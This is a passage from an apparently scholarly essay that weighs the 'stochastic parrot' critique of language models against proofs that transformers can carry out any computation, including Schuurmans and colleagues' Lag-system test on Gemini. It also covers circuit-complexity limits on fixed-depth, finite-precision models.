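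They support this with research on children. Dutch children who like watching German television don't pick up German from it. Babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers learn an object's name when they and an adult are both paying attention to it. These findings are good reason to reject the claim that children learn language just by hearing it, but they are weaker evidence about a system that learns differently and reads thousands of times more words than any child hears.

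Tal Linzen and the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern accept that reference matters but deny that speakers need contact with the things their words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms when he said "elm" because other people in his community could tell them apart. Linzen and Mandelkern argue that a model's words might refer in the same way, because it learned from text written by people whose words referred to things. If they are right, the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut does not settle whether its word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

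A defender can answer that Putnam intended to use "elm" as other English speakers do, and that a language model has no such intention. In a close reading of the parrot paper, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar point about participation: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". The disagreement therefore depends on whether a model can have intentions, which nobody can decide by inspecting the text it produces.

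In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then at Google, cited the writings of the deafblind author Helen Keller to argue that people don't need any particular sense to develop concepts. Bender objects in her lecture that he cannot show that language models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison demeans deafblind people. His example is also limited because Keller learned language through touch. Her case shows that no particular sense is necessary, but not that a learner can do without all of them.

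### Models that learn from more than text

The second premise, that a language model learns only by predicting text, is a definition, and Bender and Koller kept to it. They wrote that their arguments "do not apply" to systems trained on a different task, such as reading comprehension, because the data for such tasks include information beyond form. They also considered text combined with photos, or with records of whether a conversation succeeded, an exciting direction for research.

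Most current chatbots fall outside the definition. Gyges points out that developers also train them on images paired with text, and reward them for code that passes its tests, proofs that a proof checker accepts, and answers that people like. If the argument covers only systems trained on text prediction, he thinks it doesn't apply to the leading models of recent years, and people who use it against those models go beyond its premises.

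He is right about the scope, but he goes too far when he adds that the argument, taken literally, implies that modern models do have meaning. Bender and Koller said that a system with grounding could "conceivably" learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. A captioned photo provides some evidence of what "dog" refers to, but much less of why the person wrote the caption.

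### The 2021 definition

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues ask whether language models can be too big. Most of the paper is about the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the web, and training datasets too large to document. Its claims about meaning rely on the octopus paper, and it uses that paper's definition of a language model.

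*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that people take a model's output for meaningful text because readers imagine someone who wrote the words for a reason, even when nobody did. It says that the text a language model generates is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* illustrates the word with poker, where any single hand is random but the hands follow a definite distribution over many deals.

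The definition contains at least two claims. "Without any reference to meaning" repeats the conclusion of the form-only argument. "Haphazardly stitching together sequences" describes a process, and researchers can test that description by examining what happens inside a network. They can also test the statement that the text is not grounded in any model of the world. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the others, for instance by holding that a model has an accurate internal map of the world but still means nothing by its words.

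The paper does cite evidence about how models reach their answers, though from small early models. In one study, BERT scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. The researchers then added altered copies of the questions so that particular words no longer hinted at the answer, and BERT's score fell to the level of guessing because it had relied on those hints. A high score can therefore mislead, but a 2019 result about one model doesn't show that every language model relies on such hints.

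"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that there is any intent behind a language model's text because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio notes the easy objection that most text on the web consists of people sharing thoughts with someone. He answers that the data keep the surface of those exchanges but lose the intent behind them. He finds it harder to accept the paper's denial of any model of the reader, since an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

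### What the authors say now

Bender presents "stochastic parrot" as a description of language models. She told the Philadelphia radio station WHYY that the phrase is "a way to make vivid" that they do not understand (*Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, 2024). She has also worked on other replacements for human-sounding vocabulary. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend talking about what people build a system to do and avoiding grand metaphors about thought. If the phrase is a description, it needs a separate argument to support it. Bender's February 2026 lecture still summarizes the octopus paper's argument as before, that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form.

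In an encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she applies this to claims that language models reason. She suggests that the system models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, which the people testing it interpret as reasoning. She is right that inferring a general ability from a high test score requires further evidence. But a system could both output likely next words and reason. Her description covers the output of each forward pass and leaves open what the network computes to produce it. For example, a system may have to do a long calculation to find the likely next word after it.

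The same entry discusses a reply that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his claims about his product. Altman's joke suggests only that human speech might work by a similar process, which would need its own evidence. It does not show that models understand.

Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, wrote in a 2026 blog post that "stochastic parrot" applies to language models, not to the "AI systems" that companies build around them. Such a system may search the web, run programs and check its own results. Salvaggio makes a similar distinction in *on flocks*, where he prefers the term "stochastic flocks" for systems in which several agents work together. He doubts, though, that connecting a model to outside information changes much about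 meaning. A model that can look up a timetable may tell you correctly that your train has left, but the state of the train still reaches it as text. Searle gave the same answer to people who wanted to put his room inside a robot.

### The claim that models only repeat

Many people take "parrot" to mean that a language model can only copy or recombine its training text (the reproduction claim). Bender's *Media* page lists an October 2024 Le Monde interview headlined "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding". WHYY said that these systems "don't reason or create" and put information together based on probability. Cecil (2026), in *AI as a Fuzzy Library*, a post on a University of Pittsburgh website, compares a model to a library, where people fetch what someone else has written.

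The 2021 paper warns that people can get large models to output private information from the training data, but it does not say that models only copy. Researchers have measured how often models copy. One of the paper's authors has since written that language models are not designed to repeat text verbatim, but "parrot smaller spans of text" depending on what would probably come next.

The strength of the reproduction claim depends on how long the spans are. If they are whole paragraphs, the claim is strong, and a single new paragraph from the model would refute it. If they are single words or tokens, the claim is true but trivial, because every book in English recombines English words, including books that contain new discoveries. Even the bigram model described earlier, which only joins pairs of words and was trained on three sentences, could produce a new sentence. "It only recombines what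 it has seen" therefore sets no limit on what a model can output unless we specify the size of the pieces and the rules for joining them.

Bender has sometimes made a stronger claim about output. In a lecture reported by the Claremont Colleges' student newspaper (*Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, 2024), she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She may have meant that training to predict text does not directly reward truth. Taken literally, the statement is wrong. GPT-3 was right every time when adding two numbers below 100, while a random guess between 0 and 198 would be right about once in 200 tries.

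People also defend the reproduction claim by saying that a model merely predicts the next word. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that this describes one stage of training, and that the models it produces are very different from the ones people now use. After a model is trained with rewards, its next-word predictions are no longer guesses about what somebody on the web would have written.

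### Seven kinds of parrot

People who call models stochastic parrots may not agree with each other, because the phrase covers so many claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the critique is refuted on some readings and valid on others, and that confusion persists because nobody defined it clearly. The post distinguishes seven versions of the critique, which the last column of the table sorts by what they are about.

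| Version | What it claims about language models | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow statistics about which token comes after which | Process |
| Unreasoning | They lack the internal steps that make up reasoning, even if their answers are right | Process |
| Optimization artifact | Their skills are surface patterns that will fail on unfamiliar problems | Output |
| Frozen knowledge | They cannot change their beliefs, because their weights are fixed | Process |
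| Social normative | They cannot answer for what they say, so they don't take part in giving reasons | Social standing |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Process |
| Spiritual | They lack consciousness or some other ingredient that no computation supplies | Understanding |

The form-only argument has no row of its own. It concerns meaning and overlaps with several of the rows, but matches none of them.

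According to the post, the Markovian version is dead. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the present state. Strictly speaking, a transformer with a fixed context window fits that description, if the "state" is everything in the window. But there are far more possible windows than atoms in the universe, so no model could have counted what follows each one. The dead version is the idea that a language model looks up such counts, as an n-gram model does.

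Of the seven versions, only the optimization-artifact version directly predicts that models will get things wrong, so it is the easiest to test. According to the post, it has weakened as models have improved at problems they had not seen. Correct answers can't refute the unreasoning version, since it allows that the answers may be right. To assess it, someone would have to say which internal steps count as reasoning and then look for them. The spiritual version has little to do with parrots or probability, and no performance could refute it.

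The social version is close to a point in the 2021 paper. According to a footnote there, one way to tell real communicative intent from a program that merely steers a model toward a certain topic or style is to ask whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio's understanding of the phrase also includes systems that "operate without accountability". This is a serious complaint about how companies use language models. But a company could accept full legal responsibility for everything its chatbot writes without changing the model's weights, and the chatbot would produce the same text.

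## The case that transformers can carry out any computation

Computer scientists have largely answered the mathematical question of whether a transformer could produce any text that a computer can produce. A single forward pass does a limited amount of work, but a model can use the text it has already written as working memory. With enough room for that text, a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Researchers have proved this for transformers whose weights they chose by hand, and have argued the same for a model that Google had already released. If they are right, a language model's design does not limit which computable texts it can produce, whether or not the model understands anything.

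### How attention can replace a tape

A Turing machine's tape keeps each symbol until the machine overwrites it. A transformer has no such store and can only add to its text. In *Attention is Turing Complete*, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) solved this problem by having the transformer write a log of the machine's steps rather than the contents of the tape. At each step, the transformer needs only the symbol under the machine's head, which it can work out from the log.

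Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, teach a version of this proof with a small example. Their Turing machine checks whether the number of 1s on its tape is a power of two. Each token in the log gives the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which its head moves. Suppose the tape starts with two 1s, on squares 0 and 1. The first three steps go like this:

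- On square 0 the machine reads 1, erases it and moves right.
- On square 1 it reads 1, writes x and moves right.
- On square 2 it finds a blank, leaves it blank and moves left.

To produce the next token, the transformer first has to compute the head's position. It adds up the moves, counting +1 for right and −1 for left, and gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is on square 1. It then has to retrieve the last symbol the machine wrote there, which is the x from the second step.

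Attention does this by giving every earlier step a score. If the head is now on square h and was on square k at some earlier step, that step scores 2hk − k². This is the same as h² − (h − k)², so the score is highest when k equals h and at least 1 lower for any other square. In the example h is 1, and the three earlier steps score 0, 1 and 0. The head may have visited the same square several times, so a small bonus, larger for later steps, picks out the latest visit. The bonus is never more than a half, so a wrong square can't outscore the right one. If the head has never visited the square, the symbol there is still the one from the input, or a blank.

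Once the network has the state and the symbol, another part of it, which works like a small table of the machine's rules, turns them into the next token. Each generated token is therefore one step of the Turing machine, and if the machine stops, the transformer produces the machine's answer. Pérez and colleagues needed only four layers for this, one to read the input and three to produce the log.

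Their proof makes two assumptions that real models don't satisfy. It uses "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the positions with the highest score, while real models use "softmax" attention, which gives every position at least a little. It also assumes exact arithmetic with as many digits as necessary. Attention computes averages, so it gives the sum of the moves divided by the number of steps. In a long log these fractions get very close together, and telling them apart takes more digits. Pérez and colleagues show that without unlimited precision their transformers are not Turing-complete.

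### One transformer for every program

Pérez and colleagues build a different transformer for each Turing machine, but people use one chatbot for many tasks and put the task in the prompt. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that works this way. For every computable function, some prompt makes this transformer compute it for inputs of any length.

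The prompt is a program, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens, for a machine with two tapes, A and B. The token "AL" moves the head on tape A one square left, and "B1" writes a 1 on tape B. The token "A?", followed by three plus signs and an "@", makes the machine jump three instructions ahead if the current square on tape A holds a 1. The transformer runs the program by writing down each instruction as it carries it out, then writes the answer.

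Qiu and colleagues point out that this transformer cannot have memorized the answers, since it has finitely many weights and there are infinitely many computable functions. The prompt cannot list the answers either, because a prompt is finite and a function can have infinitely many inputs. The transformer does need its intermediate steps. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a transformer without them cannot even tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

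Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, removed the need for growing precision. Their transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it uses the same number of weights and digits of precision however long the input is. The context window holds the contents of the tape, one square per token, and the newest token also records the machine's state. In each pass, attention picks out the oldest token, and the network combines its symbol with the current state to produce a new token. The oldest token then drops out of the window. The tape thus passes through the window repeatedly, with changes wherever the machine writes something.

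In this construction, the window must be as long as the tape the machine uses. If the window is lengthened, the numbers that encode how far back each token lies must change, because they mark the oldest token, but all the other weights stay the same. Li and Wang also prove the converse, that a Turing machine can solve any problem a fixed transformer can, using about as much tape as the length of the transformer's window. What such a transformer can compute therefore depends on the length of its window.

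This simulation can be slow, because the whole tape may have to pass through the window for a single machine step. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), a follow-up for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, speeds it up by dividing the tape among many queues of different sizes. The large queues hold the parts of the tape that the machine rarely needs, so the transformer seldom has to move them. Each new token depends only on a few earlier tokens at fixed distances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 places back.

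The table compares the proofs for a machine that takes t steps and uses s squares of tape. It leaves out constant factors.

| Construction | Precision | Window | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer for each machine | grows with log t | t | t |
| One transformer, with the program in the prompt | grows with log t | t log t | t log t |
| Window as a single queue | fixed | s | t × s |
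| Window as many queues | fixed | s | t × s^c, with c as small as one likes |

For a machine with two tapes, c is 12 divided by the number of attention heads in the transformer. If the machine takes a million steps and uses a thousand squares, the first construction needs a window of about a million tokens. With a single queue, the transformer needs a window of only a thousand tokens but writes about a billion. With many queues and 120 attention heads, c is 0.1, and the transformer writes about two million tokens.

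Jiang and colleagues, also at ICLR 2026, proved that transformers with ordinary softmax attention are Turing-complete, so the result does not depend on hard attention. All these proofs let either the precision or the context window grow with the problem, and critics object that both are fixed in a real model.

### Sending the output to the back of a queue

Each of these proofs uses weights chosen for the purpose. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) asked whether an existing model could carry out any computation with the weights it already had. A long computation needs more text than such a model's context window can hold. In ordinary use, the window keeps only the latest text, and the model loses the rest.

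Schuurmans and his co-authors changed how the software around the model handles long text. The window starts at the front of the text. The model produces a token from what is in the window, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the window moves forward by one place. The text therefore works as a queue, in which each new token enters the window only after everything ahead of it has done so. If the whole text fits in the window, this is the same as ordinary decoding. Otherwise it is an odd way to run a language model, as Schuurmans and colleagues admit, because training teaches the model to predict the token that comes right after the window.

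The logician Hao Wang introduced systems that work like this in 1963 and called them "Lag systems". A Lag system has a finite list of rules, each of which pairs a short string of symbols with an output. At every step the system finds the rule that matches the front of the queue, adds the rule's output to the back, and deletes the first symbol.

Suppose the window is two symbols wide and every rule copies the first symbol. If the queue is abc, the window contains ab. The system adds a copy of a to the back and deletes the a at the front, which leaves bca. The window now contains bc, so b goes to the back and the queue becomes cab. One more step gives abc again. Every symbol has been at the front once, and nothing has been lost. Such a queue can hold the tape of a Turing machine, and other rules can change a symbol as it moves from the front to the back.

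### One machine step by hand

In the Lag system that Schuurmans and colleagues built, each symbol has up to three parts: the content of one tape square, the machine's state if the head is on that square, and a marker for moving the head. The sign # stands for the end of the tape. If the tape contains 0, 1 and 1, and the machine is in state C with its head on the middle square, the queue is 0, 1C, 1, #.

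When the Turing machine they chose reads a 1 in state C, it writes 0, moves left and goes into state E. The Lag system takes eight steps to do this. The arrow in the table marks a move to the left.

| Step | Window | Added to the back | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1C | 0 | 1C, 1, #, 0 |
| 2 | 1C, 1 | 0E← | 1, #, 0, 0E← |
| 3 | 1, # | 1 | #, 0, 0E←, 1 |
| 4 | #, 0 | # | 0, 0E←, 1, # |
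| 5 | 0, 0E← | 0E | 0E←, 1, #, 0E |
| 6 | 0E←, 1 | 0 | 1, #, 0E, 0 |
| 7 | 1, # | 1 | #, 0E, 0, 1 |
| 8 | #, 0E | # | 0E, 0, 1, # |

Most of these steps only copy a symbol. In step 2 the system writes the 0 and adds the new state, with an arrow because the head has not moved yet. In step 5 the window contains the arrow and the symbol to its left, so the system adds the state to that symbol. In step 6 it clears the state and the arrow from the old square. At the end the tape reads 0, 0, 1, and the head is on the first square in state E, as it should be. A move to the left always takes 2n steps for a queue of n symbols.

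Moving the head to the right takes far longer. The system reads a symbol and its right-hand neighbour, but what it adds to the back replaces only the first. Information can therefore pass only from a square to the one on its left, so to move the head one square to the right, the system has to send a marker left around the whole circle.

The marker also has to stop in the right place. When it arrives beside the square where it started, that square can react to it, but the message to stop must again go all the way round, and by then the marker would have moved on. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with two markers. The fast one keeps circling, and the slow one moves one place each time the fast one completes a circuit, like the hands of a clock. Once the slow marker is on the correct square, it stays there long enough for a final signal to travel round and fix the head in place.

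This takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps. With a thousand symbols in the queue, the machine takes 2,000 steps to move left and almost a billion to move right. A universal machine also takes many steps for each step of the machine it simulates. The method is therefore impractical and shows only what is possible.

Every step so far has deleted one symbol and added one, so the queue has stayed the same length. If the system could do only this, its Turing machine would be limited to the squares it started with and would not be universal. When the head moves beyond the last square, the system therefore has to add two symbols in one step, a new blank square and a new end marker. The model must produce both before the window moves on, so Schuurmans and colleagues let the model determine when its output for a given window is complete.

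### The test on Gemini

Schuurmans and colleagues used one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states and 2 tape symbols. The corresponding Lag system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, only 16 of which add two symbols to the queue. Schuurmans and colleagues represented each symbol by a pair of tokens to make the task easier for a language model. The model therefore had to produce two tokens for most rules and four for those 16.

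They put the full list of rules into a prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google model. At each step the model receives this prompt, followed by the two symbols at the front of the queue. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds so that the same input would give the same output. Then they tested all 2,027 cases. After some experimentation, they found a prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly.

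A finite number of tests can show that this system will always work, which is not true of most systems. The model receives only the fixed prompt and two symbols at a time, and the tests cover every pair of symbols that can come up before the machine halts. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, it will run the universal machine correctly on any program for any length of time. Schuurmans and colleagues expect that almost all other released models could do this too, but they tested only one.

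In each call, the model only had to find the right line in a list and copy what was on the other side of the arrow. The system's computational power comes from repeating this step with a queue that can grow.

### The earlier version with an external memory

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already run the same universal machine with another Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B. An ordinary computer program kept the tape in a memory outside the model, and each of the machine's 15 states had its own prompt. Before each call, the program inserted the symbol under the head into the prompt, so the model received a line beginning "if 0==1 then" or "if 1==1 then". The model had to reply with a short string containing the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt. The program then carried out these instructions.

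Only 29 cases needed checking, and the model got them all right. With 15 states and 2 symbols there would be 30, but in one state the machine does the same thing whatever it reads. The result was fragile, though. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to "if-then-else" conditions, so he used only "if-then".

One can object that the program did much of the computation. It fetched the symbol, wrote the new one, tracked the head's position and loaded the prompt the model had named. The model only had to check whether two digits were equal and then copy one of two strings. Schuurmans had restricted the program to simple pattern matching and counting, so that it could not be universal by itself. Even so, he and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that such programs "offload computational responsibility from the language model", which is why they developed the queue.

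The queue answers most of the objection, because the software now only adds the output to the end and moves the window. The software still has to store a queue that can grow without limit, and this storage is outside the model. But every universal machine needs unlimited memory in addition to its rules. A Turing machine's rules, for example, are universal only together with its tape.

### What a short list of rules can do

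A simple program that looked up each pair of symbols in the list of 2,027 rules could replace the language model in the proof, and it would run much faster. Schuurmans and colleagues note that a 4-gram model, which chooses each symbol from the three before it, can also simulate any Turing machine when given the queue. It needs all three because, when a rule adds two symbols, the second depends on the first as well as on the two in the window.

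Language models may only map recent symbols to a next symbol, as people who doubt them often say, but this doesn't limit what they can compute, because a short list of such mappings is enough to carry out any computation. Bender and Koller's octopus could work out anything a computer can with 2,027 pairs of stimulus and response, as long as it was allowed to write down intermediate steps and come back to them. Bender and Koller argued that it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs to keep up with what people say. Searle's man could also manage with a rulebook of 2,027 lines, though he would need a very long strip of paper with the Chinese program on it.

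The power of such a short list seems to conflict with the fact that an ordinary n-gram model cannot add. Suppose a trigram model, which uses only the last two tokens, receives "471 + 382 =", with a separate token for each digit. The last two tokens are "2" and "=", just as they are in "115 + 902 =", so the model's most probable continuation is the same for both, although the first sum is 853 and the second is 1017. Better probabilities would not help, because the two prompts differ only in tokens the model doesn't use.

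In the queue, every digit eventually comes to the front, and the rules can carry information from one part of the text to another. Ordinary decoding, by contrast, always uses the end of the text. The contents of the table also differ. Schuurmans and colleagues derived their rules from a machine already known to be universal, and word counts from a collection of text would not match the rules of such a machine. To add two numbers, they would also have to put the numbers on the queue in that machine's code, together with a program for addition.

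So the same table can be universal with one context manager but unable to add numbers with another. It makes little sense to ask whether a language model is universal without saying how the surrounding software feeds text to it.

The result is just as much a problem for people who use universality to argue that a language model is more than a table, because a table of 2,027 lines can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that any language model that always gives the same output for the same window behaves exactly like a Lag system with one rule for every possible window. For a real model, this list of rules would be far too long to store anywhere, so the model must produce its outputs some other way. But that follows from the size of the list, not from universality.

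Schuurmans and colleagues end with a conjecture that they call extreme and say they could not prove. They suspect that almost any language model with random weights is already universal, and that training on text merely makes its behaviour understandable to people. If they are right, universality does not distinguish a working chatbot from a network that produces gibberish.

### From "can be programmed" to "has learned a program"

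In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) use universality to argue against the parrot label. Their post, on the website of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, describes what they call an Associative Turing Machine. It finds items in memory by their similarity to a query, rather than by their address as an ordinary computer does. For example, the query "President of the US" brings up a name. The machine repeatedly reads from its memory and uses what it finds to update its state.

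They argue that a transformer is such a machine. Attention does the reading, and the network's other layers act as the processor. They say there is a mathematical proof that designs of this kind can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve, given enough time and memory. They say the program comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. They claim that training compiles an algorithm into the network as well as teaching the model statistics. They conclude that language models are computers "that have learned their own operating system", and not just parrots.

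The first part of this is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a transformer's design limits it to stitching together likely phrases. But we can't infer what training has produced from what the design allows. A computer that can run every program can also run very simple ones. Python is universal, for example, and a few lines of it can print random sentences from a file. Someone who calls a language model a stochastic parrot can therefore agree that it is a universal computer and still say that the program it runs only stitches together likely phrases.

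Poggio and Buchet could answer that even this would be a program written by gradient descent. But in that sense every setting of the weights is a program, even a random one, so the answer is not an argument against the parrot label. It would be one only if "program" meant something like a general procedure, such as adding numbers by carrying digits. Whether a trained model contains such a procedure depends on its actual weights and on what training can find, which no universality proof addresses.

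They describe the program in a transformer as a set of conditions and instructions, such as "If x is 5" and "Then y is 10". A model that had learned to double numbers would behave like this, but so would a model that had stored only this pair. To tell them apart, someone would have to test a number outside the model's training data, such as 7,321.

Their description of where the program is stored also needs correcting. They say it consists of pairs of keys and values in the weights, where attention compares the query with the keys and returns values. In the attention layers of a standard transformer, the weights determine only how the network calculates the keys and values from the text in the window, so the keys and values are different for every prompt. Part of what they call the stored program is therefore in the prompt, as in the construction by Qiu and colleagues.

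The test on Gemini is better evidence than a proof of this kind because it used trained weights. Schuurmans and his co-authors made up the code for the 262 symbols, so the list of rules was almost certainly not in the model's training text. The model still applied all 2,027 rules. It had evidently learned a general procedure for finding a matching line in a prompt and copying the output from it. This procedure is very simple, and the test doesn't show that the model had learned any other, such as addition.

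## What limits apply to a real model with finite memory

Unlike the transformers in most universality proofs, a model in use has both a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision, usually 16 bits or fewer. It also has a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists have proved that these restrictions lead to limits involving depth, memory and time, which would be the same for a system that understood every word it read.

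### What one forward pass can do

A forward pass goes through the same number of layers however long the text is. In 2020 the computational linguist Michael Hahn showed that, because of this, a simplified transformer in which attention always picks a single position can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Fixing a small share of the input symbols can keep attention on those symbols, so that the output depends on only a few of the others. But changing any one of the others changes whether the number of 1s is odd.

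Real attention averages over many positions, which makes it more powerful. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit that covers this case too. Their main assumption is that the number of digits in the network's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record a position in the text. A "constant-depth threshold circuit" can do anything that one pass of such a transformer can.

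A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. A threshold gate tests whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. For example, an "at most 3" gate outputs 0 on the input 110011, which has four 1s. "Constant depth" means that the longest path through the gates has the same length for every input size. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits solve.

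Threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply long numbers and determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Three layers of gates are enough for the second task, however long the string is. The first layer tests, for each odd number k, whether there are at least k 1s and whether there are at most k. The second layer combines each pair of results into a test for exactly k, and the third outputs 1 if any of those tests succeeded.

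Networks with a fixed number of layers seem unable to carry out a long chain of steps when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times, writes down each shuffle, and asks where every cup ends up. One person could work through the list in a thousand steps. A large team could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pair up the results, and finish in ten rounds. A million shuffles would take twenty rounds. The number of rounds grows with the list, so a network that works this way eventually runs out of layers.

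The cup task amounts to composing permutations of five objects. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that this is as hard as any problem that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists doubt that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve all those problems, and if the theorists are right, such circuits can't do the cup task either. This was still a conjecture in August 2026, so a cleverer method might exist.

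Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that are too hard for a single pass on long inputs. Some, but not all, of these conclusions also depend on conjectures.

| Problem | What the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|
| Composing a long list of permutations of five objects | A conjecture that these circuits are weaker than circuits of logarithmic depth |
| Deciding whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction | A conjecture that these circuits cannot solve every problem that takes polynomial time |
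| Deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula | A conjecture that these circuits cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products with one entry from each row and column | Proved |
| Deciding, in general, whether some sequence of allowed actions reaches a goal | Proved |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The result on permanents combines two proofs. Eric Allender showed in 1999 that threshold circuits cannot compute permanents if a very simple rule generates the circuit for each input length. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that such circuits can simulate a transformer.

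*Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to arithmetic with far more digits of precision than any practical model uses, so more exact arithmetic would not remove it. But Cadilhac, in *Computability and Transformers* (2026), describes a joint proof with Andy Yang and David Chiang that deeper transformers can express more.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a transformer has this limit because it processes all positions in a text at once. This parallelism makes it practical to train on huge collections of text, and they expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits. They also caution that their results apply only to sufficiently long inputs. If a network needed a few layers for each round of pairwise combination, a hundred layers could handle a very long list of shuffles.

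### What intermediate steps add

A model that can write before it answers doesn't need to do the cup task in one pass. It can write down the arrangement after each shuffle and read it back before applying the next, so each pass does only a small part of the work. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their limit does not cover a model that reads its own output.

A 2024 paper shows how much the extra steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can do the cup task and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It can solve all of these because it can simulate a Turing machine by writing a token for each step. It can't solve any others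 because an ordinary computer can run each forward pass in polynomial time, so all the passes together also take polynomial time.

The content of the steps matters as well as their number. Some researchers have added "pause tokens", meaningless filler that gives the network more positions to compute with. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that, with logarithmic precision, polynomially many pause tokens let transformers solve every problem in TC0. Pause tokens can't take a transformer beyond TC0, because it still processes the padded text in one pass. Unlike filler, a written record of where the cups are gives the model an intermediate result to use in its next step.

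Rounding is less of an obstacle than the earlier proofs suggested. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) constructed transformers that simulate Turing machines with ordinary softmax attention and rounded numbers. When the depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length, a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They also found that the same rounding can break earlier constructions on short contexts, even with 32 bits.

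They also trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote out the whole search failed once the text passed a certain length. Larger models could handle longer texts, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, as their theory had suggested. Models of the same size that regularly replaced their text with a summary solved very hard puzzles reliably. The experiment covered only one task and small models, but the results fit the view that a model's size and how it handles old text matter more than its numerical precision.

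### One fixed system or a family of models

In 2024 the blogger Hessameddin Akhlaghpour reviewed sixteen papers that claim, or seem to claim, that transformers are Turing-complete. In *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* he argued that five of the claims were wrong and that eight of the papers had proved Turing-completeness for models that differed from transformers in some essential way. Cui and colleagues say his post inspired their own paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, which makes the criticism precise.

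Their paper relies on the distinction between one fixed system that must handle inputs of every length and a family of models that get larger or more precise as inputs get longer. In their view, a proof about such a family shows what resources a task needs, but not that any one deployed model is universal.

The distinction matters because a family can compute more than any of its members. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a family of circuits, with an unrelated circuit for each input length, can solve problems that no algorithm can solve, since each circuit could have the right answers for its length built in. The families in the universality proofs are much more restricted. A single procedure generates all their members, and in Li and Wang's construction only the codes for positions change when the window gets longer. Such a family resembles one machine that gets more tape when it needs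 it. But a deployed model can't lengthen its own window, so Cui and colleagues are right that the proofs leave a gap.

They then asked what a fixed transformer can do with different context managers. They allowed only simple managers, because one that could run Python programs would make the system universal whatever the model did.

Suppose the software fills the window with text, has the model summarize it, and replaces the text with the summary before reading on. Cui and colleagues proved that a Turing machine with a fixed amount of working memory can simulate this system. The machine reads the input once, from left to right. It copies tokens into a work area the size of the window, calculates what the transformer would write, and erases the old text after each summary. Everything the system has kept from the text it has read fits in that area.

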